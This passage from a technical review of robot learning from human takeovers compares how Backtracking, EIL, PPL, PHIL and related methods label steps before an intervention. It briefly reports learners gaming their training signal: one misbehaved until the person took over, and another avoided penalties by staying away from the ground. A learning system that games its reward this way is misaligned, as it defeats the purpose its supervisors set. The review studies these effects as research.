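Backtracking, a technique from *Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning* (Bi, Dhiman and colleagues, 2020), is also meant to allow for reaction delay. It rewrites the robot's last M actions before a takeover and adds them to the training data as examples to copy, rather than marking any steps as bad.

The new actions lie between what the robot did M steps before the takeover and what the person did on taking over. Suppose M is 4, the robot was steering straight ahead (0) four steps before the takeover, and the person steers at −0.8, where −1 is full left. With evenly spaced values, the actions for the three steps in between become −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6. The learner then has examples of turning gradually before the point where the person had to turn sharply.

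Backtracking gives the learner an alternative action, which a bad label can't do. But it has its own window length, M, because it assumes that the robot's action M steps before the takeover was good. If M is too short, the interpolation starts from a bad action. If M is too long, Backtracking adds steering to steps that needed none, although the earliest of these change only a little. The interpolated actions are also guesses. A driver who reacts late may have to steer hard because the car has already drifted, and even a fraction of that steering could be too much for the earlier steps.

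In the CARLA driving simulator, cars trained with Backtracking drove longer and further before needing help than cars trained only on the person's actions. So the steps before a takeover can be useful once someone corrects them. But Bi and colleagues don't give the value of M or compare different values, and they describe their approximation of what the driver wanted as a heuristic that future work should replace.

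The experiments did vary a different length, the number of frames k between the current frame and a predicted sub-goal. In the full system, an upper level predicts the sub-goal and a lower level chooses actions to reach it. After a late takeover, the car soon returns to the path it would have followed after a prompt one, so the delay has less effect on a sub-goal far enough ahead. However, a sub-goal too far ahead is hard for the lower level to follow. At 4 frames a second, the tested values of k ranged from 1 to 15 frames (0.25 to 3.75 seconds), and 5 frames (1.25 seconds) worked best.

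## What goes wrong when the takeover comes before the error

When the driver takes over before anything has gone wrong, every step in the window is wrongly marked as bad, whatever the window's length. In the car example, the drift would have begun at step 100, but one driver saw it coming and took over at step 95. A 15-step window marks steps 80 to 94 as bad, although the car drove acceptably in all of them. A 5-step window produces five wrong labels instead of fifteen, and only a window of zero produces none. The labels are also wrong if the driver misjudged the car and it would never have drifted.

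Supervisors often take over early on purpose. *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (2020) describes an observer who predicts that the policy will fail and takes control before it does. This is good safety practice, and how often people do it probably depends on how easy it is. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's model, taking over requires some effort, and if that effort is close to zero, the person may take over continually.

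### The log contains no bad driving

The takeover at step 95 comes before the learner would have drifted, so the log has no example of drifting. EIL still has to assign a high cost to something, and the only steps marked bad are fifteen steps of ordinary driving. Even a reviewer with perfect hindsight could only delete the wrong labels, because the recording contains no drift to mark as bad. HG-DAgger ignores the labels, but it still misses an example of recovering from a drift, because the driving it copies from step 95 is ordinary lane-keeping.

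Spencer and colleagues found a related effect when they varied the strictness of their simulated expert. The strictest expert had to supply more steps than a moderate one, yet its learner made larger errors. They attribute this to the strict expert preventing mistakes, which keeps the learner from visiting a variety of states. At the other extreme, an expert who almost never takes over gives the learner almost no corrections or demonstrations.

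The experiment supports the point about missing states but provides little evidence about wrong labels, because the strict expert had a higher standard and, by that standard, never took over early.

Pronovost and colleagues came closer to testing unnecessary takeovers. Their learner had to land a simulated spacecraft in Lunar Lander, a standard test task, and they added random emergency stops when nothing was wrong. Each stop ended the run, so the learner got no data on what would have happened next. The table shows how often the trained policies landed successfully.

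| Chance of a false stop during a run | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66% | 99% |
| 40% | 58% | 97% |
| 80% | 47% | 92% |
| 95% | 38% | 85% |
| 99% | 59% | 61% |

RIFT, which stays close to its starting policy, performed well until nearly every run contained a false stop. RLIF's results show no clear trend, and their margins of error are roughly 15 to 25 percentage points. Pronovost and colleagues attribute RIFT's decline to the missing data. When they instead made the supervisor miss 99% of the stops it should have made, RIFT still landed 95% of the time.

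Random stops are probably easier to learn from than a nervous driver's takeovers. Random stops occur everywhere at the same rate, so they penalise all actions about equally and barely change which action looks best. A nervous driver keeps taking over at the same few places, so the penalties concentrate on the actions that lead up to them.

### The same state counts as good in one run and bad in another

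Suppose the car passes the same point in ten drives and does the same thing there each time. In three of the drives, the driver takes over within the next 15 steps. EIL then has three bad labels and seven good ones for the same state and action. A learner that minimises the number of violated labels will treat the step as good, because that violates three labels instead of seven. If six of the ten labels are bad, it will treat the step as bad, because that violates only four. A few nervous takeovers may therefore have no effect, until a few more make the learner treat the step as bad.

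The hinge losses that EIL actually trains on behave differently. With n_g good labels and n_b bad ones, the loss for a cost of Q is

n_g · max(0, Q − B) + n_b · max(0, B − Q).

If there is at least one label of each kind, this loss is zero when Q equals the threshold B and positive everywhere else. The cost Q therefore settles at exactly B, whichever label is more common. Adding the margin m that the printed losses lack would restore the majority vote. Raising Q by one unit between B and B + m would then change the loss by n_g − n_b, so Q would settle at B if most labels are good and at B + m if most are bad.

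| Bad labels out of 10 | Violations if treated as good | Violations if treated as bad | Cost with the printed losses | Cost with a margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | B | B |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | B | B |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | B | B + m |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | B | B + m |

In practice, the flip would be less clear-cut, because the cost function has far fewer weights than there are states, and labels on neighbouring states also affect the result. Rating an action as bad changes the driving only if another action in that state has a lower cost. A learner that drops the steps marked bad has no such threshold, because the remaining examples all show the same action.

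The share of bad labels at a point is the share of passes in which a takeover follows within ℓ steps. Lengthening the window can raise this share but never lower it. If a driver takes over before a narrow gap on six drives out of ten, a 15-step window labels most of the last 15 steps of the approach bad on more than half of the drives, and a 30-step window can do the same to twice as much road.

Spencer and colleagues tested an inconsistent supervisor in CarRacing, a simulated driving task in which the learner learns from images. The expert was a trained neural network that chose the steering and decided when to take over. It often gave very different scores to states that looked alike, so it judged some bad states to be good and some good ones to be bad. EIL and HG-DAgger at first needed fewer samples than DAgger to learn, but then both stopped improving. Spencer and colleagues consider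 this a good indication of how a novice supervisor might affect training.

HG-DAgger doesn't use good and bad labels, so contradictory labels can't fully explain the plateau. The expert was also more consistent than it seems. The learner's cost function was a weighted sum of the expert network's own internal features. Its 27 adjustable numbers were enough to reproduce the expert's final layer exactly. A learner that did so would match the expert on every takeover and every action to copy. It would violate only the labels on earlier steps in the window, which the expert had found acceptable. The experiment doesn't show how much those labels contributed to the plateau.

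### Avoiding places that the task requires

Wrong labels do the most harm where the robot has no other way to complete the task. Mandlekar and colleagues call such places bottlenecks, regions where progress requires a precise sequence of actions, such as pushing a coffee pod into its holder. In their account, people tend to take over when the robot has trouble entering a bottleneck and return control once it is through. The window then labels the approach to the bottleneck as bad, even though every successful run includes it. A learner that penalises the approach may learn to avoid the coffee machine.

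Pronovost and colleagues created a situation like this in Lunar Lander. Their stop rule ended a run if the craft descended too fast near the ground. They compared three versions, in which the forbidden speeds had no, partial or full overlap with the speeds of a competent landing. When the speeds overlapped, a good landing could trigger the stop.

RLIF learned to avoid the stops by staying away from the ground. RIFT still landed, but where the rule overlapped with competent landings, it came down more slowly than the expert or its own starting policy. It also learned to circle back and try again if its first attempt failed.

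RLIF stayed away from the ground even when the rule didn't overlap with competent landings, so premature stops can't be the main reason it failed. It was trained on the penalty alone, so nothing rewarded it for landing. RIFT's slower descent is better evidence of the effect of premature stops, because it appeared when the rule began to stop competent landings. It shows that a learner can adapt to a supervisor who steps in too soon and still complete the task. A slow landing may be fine, but a car that crawls through every gap is a nuisance. These supervisors were fixed formulas, and the penalty fell only on the step that triggered the stop. A 15-step window would also have penalised earlier steps in the approach.

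Avoiding a place could also lead to more takeovers. Suppose the learner now hesitates 15 steps before the narrow gap. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to take over when progress stalls, so the driver takes over there, and the method marks the 15 steps before that as bad. Each round of training could push the marked stretch further back along the road. EIL partly protects against this by keeping the good labels from earlier rounds. So far, this cycle is only a prediction from the labelling rule.

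A learner that drops the window doesn't learn to avoid the approach, but it has fewer examples of it. Mandlekar and colleagues provide a rough upper limit on how much this hurts performance. They used a simulated task in which a robot arm threads a rod through a ring. For data collected with each of three methods, they trained policies with and without the robot's own steps.

| Method used to collect the data | Success without the robot's steps | Success with them |
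|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| Cloning of all steps | 72.0% | 74.7% |
| IWR | 81.3% | 86.0% |

Dropping every robot step lowered the results by 3 to 5 percentage points, about as much as they varied between training runs. The window's steps are only a small part of the robot's data, so dropping them should usually lower the results less, except at a place where the driver takes over every time.

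### How many early takeovers a window can tolerate

The model in the previous section assumed that every lag was positive, with lags of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 steps equally likely. Suppose instead that 40% of takeovers come before the error and the other 60% have those five lags. When a takeover comes early, every step in the window is mislabelled, which adds ℓ wrong labels. The table gives the average number of wrong labels per takeover.

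| Window | Wrongly blamed | Missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 6.0 | **8.0** |
| 10 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 8.2 |
| 15 | 7.8 | 1.8 | 9.6 |
| 20 | 11.6 | 0.6 | 12.2 |
| 25 | 16.0 | 0 | 16.0 |

If both kinds of error count equally, the best window falls from 15 steps to 5, and even that window removes only one error in nine. The 15-step window is then slightly worse than no window, and it stops being useful once 37.5% of takeovers are early.

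The quantile rule still applies if early takeovers count as lags of zero or less. The best window length is therefore zero once the share of early takeovers reaches g/(g + b), where g is the penalty for a missed step and b is the penalty for a wrongly blamed one. If the penalties are equal, this threshold is 50%.

| Early takeovers | Best window if b = g | Best window if b = 3g | Best window if g = 3b |
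|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| 20% | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| 40% | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A learner that penalises the window probably resembles the third column, where wrongly blaming a step does a lot of harm, and should stop using the window once a quarter of takeovers are early. A learner that only drops the steps is closer to the last column and can keep using the window with many more early takeovers. The model treats errors as independent, so it leaves out the harm that builds up when early takeovers recur in the same place.

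How often people take over early depends partly on how good the robot is. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people each supervise a robot arm through 64 attempts to place a shape in the hole of the matching colour. Participants could push the arm onto a different path at any time. The researchers had planned every movement in advance, so they knew which attempts would have succeeded without help. For half of the participants, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of attempts, and for the other half, 25%.

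| Measure | Competent arm | Incompetent arm |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be successes that people corrected | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Would-be failures that people let pass | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Unnecessary corrections, as a share of all corrections | About 23% | Under 1% |

Wang and colleagues had expected more unnecessary corrections for the incompetent arm. They suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. People also corrected the competent arm about 0.8 seconds sooner when it moved efficiently, and about 1.2 seconds sooner when it exaggerated its movements to make its goal clear. At 10 steps a second, those differences are 8 and 12 steps, both more than half of a 15-step window.

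If this carries over to learning robots, the share of early takeovers could rise as the robot improves, and a window that suited the first round would then be too long for later ones. Wang and colleagues had expected people to trust the competent arm more and so correct it later. That could still happen when one person watches a robot improve, but the experiment didn't test this because neither arm improved during it. Participants also believed their pay depended on the number of successes, which gave them a reason to step in when in doubt. They varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points around the 9.8% average, so a few very cautious people may account for much of that average.

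When 23% of takeovers are unnecessary, the best window in the model is 10 steps if wrongly blaming a good step counts as much as missing a bad one, and 5 steps if it counts three times as much.

### When an early takeover is right about the risk

The bad labels on steps 80 to 94 may be defensible. The driver had a reason to take over, and a car about to leave its lane may already be in a worse position than one that isn't. Pronovost and colleagues make a similar point formally, that a policy that never triggers a takeover has to avoid both the actions that trigger one and any earlier action that makes one unavoidable. If the car entered a bend too fast at step 90 and could no longer stay in its lane, the error began at step 90, even though nothing had visibly gone wrong, and the takeover at step 95 came after it.

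EIL's planning gives the defence some extra support, because each label applies to a path of 15 steps. From step 85 onwards, the planned path could reach step 100, where the drift would have begun. If those paths already left the lane, ten of the fifteen labels are right. But the car makes a new plan at every step, so the paths it considered at step 85 may have been fine, and the drift may have come from later ones.

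Labelling the steps before an early takeover as bad is defensible if the learner could have acted more safely at those steps and still completed the task. For example, a robot moving quickly towards a glass jar could slow down, and an early takeover is a good reason for it to do so. The labelling is not defensible at a bottleneck, where the approach is risky for everyone and can't be avoided. As a rough check, if the person's own demonstrations pass through the same states in the same way, the learner shouldn't treat that behaviour as bad.

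The risk may also come from the learner's lack of skill. It makes sense to take over from a beginner before a narrow gap, but much less so once the learner can drive through it reliably. EIL retrains on the labels from every round, so steps labelled bad in the first round keep that label after the learner has become skilled enough to handle them. A method that discarded old labels, or gave them less weight, would suit this kind of risk better.

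Wang and colleagues argue that an unnecessary correction does less harm than a missing one, because it still shows the robot how to do the task properly, whereas an uncorrected failure may pass as a success. This is convincing for a learner that only copies corrections, but it doesn't cover one that also penalises the steps before them.

### Takeovers that come too late for the window

A late takeover causes the opposite error. If the driver takes over at step 120, the start of the drift falls outside the 15-step window and counts as good driving. EIL then learns that starting to drift is acceptable, and a cloning method copies the drift. But the bad steps are in the log, so a better labelling rule could still find them, unlike after an early takeover.

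When Pronovost and colleagues delayed the emergency stop in Lunar Lander, RLIF's success rate fell from 62% with no delay to between 27% and 46% for delays of 4 to 20 steps, and to 1% for a delay of 32 steps. The margins of error are wide, so only the drop to 1% is clear. RIFT succeeded at least 99% of the time at every delay, including 64 steps. Late stops therefore did RIFT less harm than very frequent false stops, at least in this task.

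Early and late takeovers in the same log don't cancel out. Suppose one driver takes over at step 95 and another takes over at step 120, on the same road with the same learner.

| Steps | What the car does if left alone | Label after takeover at 95 | Label after takeover at 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–94 | Stays in its lane | Bad | Good |
| 100–104 | Begins to drift | None | Good |
| 105–119 | Drifts further | None | Bad |

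The start of the drift has only good labels, while the ordinary driving before it has one good label and one bad. A learner trained on these labels would rate beginning to drift above staying in the lane. No single window length works for both runs, because the first needs a window of zero steps and the second needs one of 20.

Jiang and colleagues let operators preview a robot's next movements and found that mixing takeover timings can be very harmful for some learners. They trained policies on five episodes in which operators used the preview to take over early, on five without the preview, or on a mixture of two of one kind and three of the other. One learner copied the corrections, as in HG-DAgger. The other also learned to prefer each correction to the action the robot had predicted at the same moment. The table gives success rates averaged over four real-robot tasks, with 25 test runs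 per task.

| Learner | Without preview | With preview | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies corrections | 37% | 40% | 52% |
| Also learns from rejected actions | 31% | 54% | 12% |

The copying learner got its best results with the mixture on all four tasks, and the other learner got its worst. The number of test runs can't explain a gap this large, although there were only five training episodes for each task and Jiang and colleagues don't explain the collapse. The rejected actions were predictions that the robot never carried out, so wrong labels on past steps can't be the cause. Both kinds of episode were useful on their own, so the other learner apparently had trouble with the combination. A log from several supervisors, or from one whose habits change, is likely to contain a similar mixture.

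## Labelling what the robot would have done next

When a driver takes over before an error, the log contains no bad driving, but the robot may still have been about to drive badly. Some methods therefore give the negative label to an action that the robot proposed but never carried out. If the driver takes over at step 95, these methods label what the robot was going to do from step 95 onwards as bad, and they don't penalize steps 80 to 94.

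Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), from *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025), labels the actions the learner would have taken, one state at a time. While the person is in control, the learner proposes an action at every step. PVP trains a value function towards +1 for the person's action and −1 for the learner's proposal, and the policy picks the action with the highest value. The −1 can't be an ordinary reward, because the log doesn't show which state the proposal would have led to. Rewarding the person's steps with +1 and leaving out the −1 failed completely in a preliminary experiment, because the learner could get the most reward by misbehaving until the person took over.

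These labels cover only the states in which the person was in control. PVP spreads them to other states by moving each step's value towards the discounted value of the next step. Without this spreading, the success rate in the MetaDrive driving simulator fell from 86% to 22%.

### A forecast and a preference

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, instead spread the label by forecasting what the robot would have done next. Their method, PPL, works in blocks of 10 steps, and each block lasts one second in the driving task.

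1. The learner proposes an action for the current state.
2. A predictor calculates where the robot would go over the next 10 steps if it kept repeating that action, and the screen shows the path.
3. If the path looks bad, the person takes control for the next 10 steps. Otherwise, the learner carries on.
4. At every step that the person controls, PPL records the person's action a_h and the learner's proposal a_n, and makes a new forecast from that state. It then stores a preference for a_h over a_n at the current state and at each of the first L predicted states.

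With L = 4, every human-controlled step produces five preferences, so a 10-step takeover produces 50.

Cai and colleagues train the policy π on the sum of two losses:

- −log π(a_h | s), averaged over the states s in which the person was in control;
- −log σ(β log π(a_h | s̃) − β log π(a_n | s̃)), averaged over the stored preferences, where s̃ is the state that the preference applies to.

The first loss copies the person, as in HG-DAgger. The second falls as the person's action becomes more likely relative to the learner's proposal. As in HAPO, σ is the logistic function, and β is 0.1 in the experiments. If the policy is equally likely to choose either action, the preference loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.58 when the person's action is 10 times as likely, and to 0.41 when it is 1,000 times as likely. The slope at that point is still two thirds of what it was at the start, so training keeps widening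 the gap long after the person's action has become the more likely one. A wrong preference would therefore keep doing harm, and the copying loss has to limit how far the policy shifts.

### Does the person's action still fit four steps later?

The person chose a_h for the state they were in, but PPL also labels it as preferred in forecast states that the robot never reached. Suppose the car is heading for a parked van, the learner proposes going straight (0), and the person steers at −0.4, where −1 is full left. Four steps into the forecast, the car would be closer to the van and might need −0.7. Steering at −0.4 would be too little but still better than going straight, so the preference is right even though copying the action would be wrong. Eight steps in, the car might be so close that only braking helps, and the preference would then teach nothing useful.

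Cai and colleagues tested variants of the method with a simulated expert, a neural network trained in advance by reinforcement learning. They trained each variant for 10,000 steps.

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| Full PPL | 81% |
| Random actions in place of the person's in the preferences | 45% |
| Copying the person, with no preferences | 42% |
| Random actions in place of the learner's in the preferences | 38% |
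| Copying the person's action in the predicted states | 36% |
| Preferences, without copying the person | 4% |

Copying the person's action in the predicted states did slightly worse than not using those states, which fits the van example. The gain comes from comparing the two actions, and both must be the real ones. This is better evidence for the labels than most experiments on backward windows give, because the same simulated expert supervised every variant and only the training changed. But each variant collected its own data, so a better policy early on also led to better data later.

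The assumption is weakest when the person responds with a habitual rescue, such as braking. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022) introduced HACO, a method that learns from takeovers and limits how much the learner relies on them. Its cars drove slowly and often gave way at junctions, because people usually brake to rescue a car. PPL would apply the same braking to five states at once. Cai and colleagues list as a limitation their assumption that the expert always knows the best correction and carries it out accurately.

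### What the forecast leaves out

PPL's predictor repeats a single action, whereas the real learner would choose a new one at every step. When a car is correctly driving straight toward a bend, the forecast will show it leaving the road within a second, even though the learner may have been about to turn. A person who trusts the forecast will take over unnecessarily. The forecast can also miss a real mistake. In the running example, the drift begins at step 100. If a bad decision at that step causes it, a forecast from step 95 that repeats the current steering won't show the drift.

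In the main experiments, the predictor ran the simulator forward, so it could forecast exactly how the car and other traffic would respond to a repeated action. Cai and colleagues also tried a simple formula for the car's motion that treats all other traffic as stationary. Success fell only from 81% to 78%, which suggests that an exact simulator isn't necessary for forecasts this short.

They then added random noise to the predicted states. In driving and in a table-wiping task, PPL still outperformed every other method with noise of up to 25% of the size of the state vector. In a task where a robot arm placed a metal ring over a cylinder, it did so with noise of up to 12.5%. Real forecasting errors may do more harm because they tend to repeat. A predictor that assumes other cars stand still makes the same error every time one pulls out, while random errors partly cancel out over thousands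 of preferences.

### How far ahead the preference should reach

In the driving task, success rose as L increased from 2 to 4, then levelled off and eventually fell. With L between 3 and 5, PPL did better after 10,000 steps than PVP did after 15,000. Cai and colleagues set L to 4 for driving and table wiping and to 6 for the ring task, but they report results across a range of L values only for driving.

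L is a fixed number of steps, like the length of a backward window, but the best L depends on how quickly the right response changes as the robot continues, not on how long the person takes to react. The best L for this car was about 0.4 seconds, and a faster car might need a different one.

A theorem in the paper describes the trade-off. Let J be the expected discounted reward of a policy, π_h the person's policy and π_n the learner's. Then

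J(π_h) − J(π_n) ≤ U/(1 − γ) · ( √[ (ε + 4(βM + log 2) · δ_pref)/(2β) + βM²/8 ] + 2δ_dist ).

The two δ terms are total variation distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

- δ_dist compares the states that the learner visits with the states in the preference data. A larger L should reduce it, because the data then cover more of the places where the learner would go.
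- δ_pref compares the stored pairs of actions with the pairs that the person and the learner would really choose in those states. A larger L increases it, because the person's action becomes outdated.
- ε is how much worse the learner fits the preferences than the person's own policy does.
- U is the most that the choice of a single action can change the future reward under the person's policy, and M limits how much more likely (in logarithms) either policy can make one action than another.

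The bound gives a reason to expect that an intermediate L works best, but it can't be used to calculate that L. Since a single action adds at most U to the gap, the gap can't exceed U/(1 − γ) anyway, and the theorem is informative only when the large bracket is below 1. With β = 0.1 and M = 3, for example, no action is more than about 20 times as likely as another. With these values, the bracket reaches 1 when δ_pref is about 0.045, even if ε and δ_dist are both zero, so a mismatch of less than 5% in the pairs makes the bound useless.

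The theorem also has a problem with continuous actions, which all the experiments used. The preference data contain a finite list of exact steering values, while the policies spread their probability over a continuous range. By the paper's definitions, the distance between the two is therefore 1 for every L. δ_dist is also 1 for every L, because the states are continuous too. A version of the theorem that treated nearby states and actions as similar might avoid this. For now, the evidence for choosing L = 4 comes from the sweep.

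### The comparison with other methods

Five university students with driving licences and gaming experience took part in the human experiments. They practised until they completed ten successful runs in a row. Each method then had 10,000 steps of supervised training in MetaDrive, which took about 12 minutes for PPL. The table also includes results with simulated experts.

| Method | Steps controlled by the person | Driving, human expert | Driving, simulated expert | Table wiping, simulated expert | Ring task, simulated expert |
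|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPL | 29% | 76% | 80% | 80% | 51% |
| PVP | 49% | 46% | 56% | 58% | 35% |
| IWR | 52% | 23% | 33% | 51% | 29% |
| HACO | 63% | 11% | 36% | 48% | 15% |
| EIL | 69% | 1% | 11% | 53% | 25% |

PPL had the highest success rate in every column and needed the least help from the person. With the simulated expert, it used 6,000 steps for driving, compared with 10,000 for the others, and half as many as the others for table wiping. The margins of error on the human results are between 1 and 10 percentage points, so the lead over PVP is clear. All the experiments took place in simulation.

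The table doesn't show how much people benefited from seeing the forecasts, since no group supervised PPL without them.

### What EIL's 1% shows

The conditions were probably bad for EIL, so its poor result is weaker evidence against backward windows than it first seems. For every method, the simulated expert took over whenever the forecast contained a crash, a departure from the road or very slow driving. The human participants were told to intervene only when the predicted path looked unsafe, illegal or different from what they wanted. These instructions make no exception for EIL, so the people who supervised it probably saw forecasts and took over early too. After an early takeover, a backward window mostly marks acceptable steps as bad.

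But Cai and colleagues don't give the length of EIL's window, so the result isn't evidence for or against a 15-step window. They also don't describe how they adapted EIL to continuous steering and acceleration. The original method chose the best-scoring of 64 ready-made paths.

IWR and HACO have no backward window and also did badly with human experts. The small amount of training partly explains the poor results. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, people supervised several of the same methods in MetaDrive for much longer, using a keyboard.

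| Method | Total steps | Success |
|---|---|---|
| PVP | 40,000 | 86% |
| IWR | 45,000 | 47% |
| HACO | 40,000 | 14% |
| HG-DAgger | 51,000 | 5% |

With at least four times as much training, PVP and IWR roughly doubled their success, HACO barely improved, and HG-DAgger still failed almost every time. EIL is essentially HG-DAgger with extra labels, so those labels may not be the cause of a very low EIL score in this simulator.

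The variants of PPL provide a closer comparison. The variant that only copied the person is much the same as HG-DAgger, and it reached 42% with the simulated expert after 10,000 steps. EIL reached 11% with the same expert, takeover rule and amount of training. This suggests that EIL's labels made the learner worse, unless the adaptation to continuous actions caused the difference.

EIL's frequent takeovers may have made the labels even worse. The person controlled 69% of the steps, so the learner rarely drove for long. If takeovers had been spread randomly among the 10-step blocks, a 15-step window would have marked about 80% of the learner's steps as bad. Takeovers probably came in clusters, which would lower this figure, but the labels could still hardly have separated good driving from bad.

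On the two robot-arm tasks, the simulated expert also relied on forecasts, taking over when the predicted reward was too low, and EIL did about as well as IWR. EIL doesn't always fail with forecast-based takeovers, so its 1% in driving is weak evidence about backward windows in general.

### Recording what the policy would have done

PPL has to predict the states in which it applies its preferences. PHIL (Proactive Human-in-the-Loop), a method from Jiang and colleagues, avoids this by comparing two action sequences that start from the same real state. Their operators previewed a real robot's movements.

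The operator wears a headset that draws the gripper's planned path in the real workspace, where depth is easier to judge than on a flat screen. The operator holds a trigger to control the arm and releases it to return control to the policy. The policy predicts a chunk of 30 actions, which lasts 1.5 seconds at 20 actions a second, and replaces it with a new one every 10 steps. It keeps predicting on the same schedule while the operator is in control, but the robot doesn't carry out those actions.

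PHIL pairs each of these unused chunks with the 30 actions that the robot carried out from the same moment, and treats the executed actions as better. Suppose the policy makes predictions at steps 90, 100, 110 and 120, and the operator takes over at step 95 and lets go at step 128.

| Prediction made at step | Treated as rejected? | Preferred actions |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | No, because it came before the takeover | – |
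| 100 | Yes | Steps 100–129 |
| 110 | Yes | Steps 110–139 |
| 120 | No, because the operator accepted it by letting go | – |

The operator stepped in because of the prediction from step 90, which is the only one they clearly rejected. PHIL doesn't use it, because the rule covers only predictions made during the takeover. PHIL treats those later predictions as rejected because the operator kept holding the trigger.

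Lag is also a problem at the end of a takeover. The operator may be slow to let go after the robot's predictions become acceptable, or may keep control simply to finish a movement. PHIL excludes only the last prediction, so it tolerates a delay of up to about half a second. If the predictions became acceptable at step 110 and the operator took almost a second to let go, PHIL would wrongly treat the prediction from step 110 as rejected. PPL excludes none, and counts every proposal made while the person is in control as worse than what the person did.

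The preferred actions can include some of the robot's own. In the example, the robot was back in control for the last 12 of the 30 actions starting at step 110. Including those 12 seems reasonable if the operator let go at the right time, since they followed from a plan the operator had approved. It also allows a takeover shorter than 1.5 seconds to produce a complete pair.

Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, don't readily provide the probabilities that PPL's loss requires. PHIL therefore uses the policy's usual imitation loss ℓ instead. It calculates Δ = ℓ(rejected chunk) − ℓ(preferred chunk) and minimises −log σ(βΔ), along with the ordinary imitation loss on the original demonstrations.

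One weakness is that Δ can grow without the policy getting any better at the correction. If ℓ starts at 0.5 for both chunks, then rises to 0.9 for the rejected one and 0.7 for the preferred one, Δ improves from 0 to 0.2 although the policy now fits both chunks less well. PPL's copying loss counteracts this by training directly on the person's actions. In PHIL, only the original demonstrations counteract it. This may partly explain why PHIL did so badly on a mixture of early and late takeovers, but the experiments didn't test that.

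### Tests on real robots

Jiang and colleagues used four tasks: picking up a banana, folding a towel, cooking a carrot in a pot with a lid, and putting a lemon in a drawer. They trained a diffusion policy on all four and X-VLA, a pretrained vision-language-action model, on the last three. Each policy started with 3 to 30 demonstrations and then learned from five episodes with corrections. The table shows success rates averaged over all tasks and numbers of demonstrations, with 25 test runs for each combination.

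| Method | Diffusion policy | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Before corrections | 30.0% | 31.6% |
| HG-DAgger, without preview | 44.0% | 57.8% |
| Residual policy, without preview | 51.0% | – |
| PHIL, with preview | 70.3% | 76.9% |

The residual policy learns the difference between the rejected and corrected actions and adds it to the original policy's output. Each average covers 225 to 300 test runs, so PHIL's lead isn't the result of too few runs. But PHIL differs from HG-DAgger both in giving its operators the preview and in learning from rejected chunks. The residual policy also learns from rejected chunks, though in a different way and without the preview.

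A further test with the diffusion policy and the fewest demonstrations separates the effect of the preview from that of the rejected chunks.

| Task | Copying, no preview | PHIL, no preview | Copying, preview | PHIL, preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 56% | 48% | 56% | 56% |
| Towel | 48% | 36% | 40% | 68% |
| Carrot | 24% | 24% | 28% | 52% |
| Lemon | 20% | 16% | 36% | 40% |

With the preview, learning from rejected chunks helped a lot with the towel and the carrot, and made little or no difference on the other two tasks. Without the preview, it never helped and may have done slight harm. Each figure comes from only 25 runs, so the difference between two figures has a standard error of about 13 points, and only the two large gains stand out from the noise. The pattern still makes sense, because the operator's first actions after a late takeover often undo a mistake, and PHIL then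 learns to prefer undoing to whatever the policy had planned. After an early takeover, the operator's actions carry on with the task.

Counts of unnecessary recoveries support this explanation. These are movements that look like recovering from an error when none has occurred. In 120 successful runs, policies trained with HG-DAgger on corrections without the preview made 214 of them, and policies trained on corrections with the preview made 21. Both used similar amounts of correction data.

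EIL labelled the learner's own steps to address HG-DAgger's weaving, but here earlier takeovers removed most of the unwanted recoveries without such labels. But the count of recoveries covers only successful runs, so it doesn't show whether these policies were worse at recovering when they needed to.

The operator chose each action as the situation developed, so PHIL doesn't need to assume that an action stays right in later states. It does assume that the preview is a fair guide to what the robot will do. The robot normally carries out only the first 10 of the 30 predicted actions before it predicts again, so an operator may take over because of a movement late in the preview that the next prediction would have replaced. The preview also shows where the gripper will go but not what will happen to the towel.

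Neither method can detect an unnecessary takeover. If a nervous operator steps in before a good movement, both methods will train the robot to prefer the operator's way of doing it. This is less damaging than a wrong label from a backward window, because the robot at least learns an alternative that a person has carried out, such as the operator's way of approaching a narrow gap.

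## Working out which steps to blame without a fixed window

When a human takes over late, the robot's mistake is somewhere in the earlier steps. A fixed window always places it the same number of steps back, and PPL and PHIL don't search the steps before the takeover for it. Other methods try to infer from the data where the mistake began, or at least which of the robot's actions are worth repeating.

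### A probability for each step

Each step can be labelled with a probability of being bad instead of simply as good or bad. A precedent for such soft labels is TAMER, a method in which a person rates an agent's behaviour while watching it. As *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, TAMER assumes a probability distribution for the person's delay in responding and uses it to divide each rating among earlier steps. *Deep TAMER* (2017) uses a uniform distribution from 0.2 to 4 seconds. According to *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), uniform distributions are common, but which distribution is best is unclear and largely unexplored.

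Spencer and colleagues suggest something similar for EIL. They note that having several supervisors, or imperfect ones, would require more care, and that a way to infer αL could draw on a Bayesian method by Loftin and colleagues. They don't develop the idea, so the following example doesn't come from any of these papers.

A step that comes k steps before the takeover is bad if the lag is at least k. Its soft label is therefore

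p = P(L ≥ k).

Suppose the driver takes over at step 115. In the table's first column of probabilities, lags of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 steps are equally likely. In the next column, 40% of takeovers come before any error and the other 60% have those five lags.

The log can also provide evidence about a particular takeover. Suppose the car starts moving sideways at step 105, and that this is three times as likely if the error began then as otherwise. Bayes' rule triples the weight of a 10-step lag, from 0.12 to 0.36, and then divides all the weights by their new total of 1.24.

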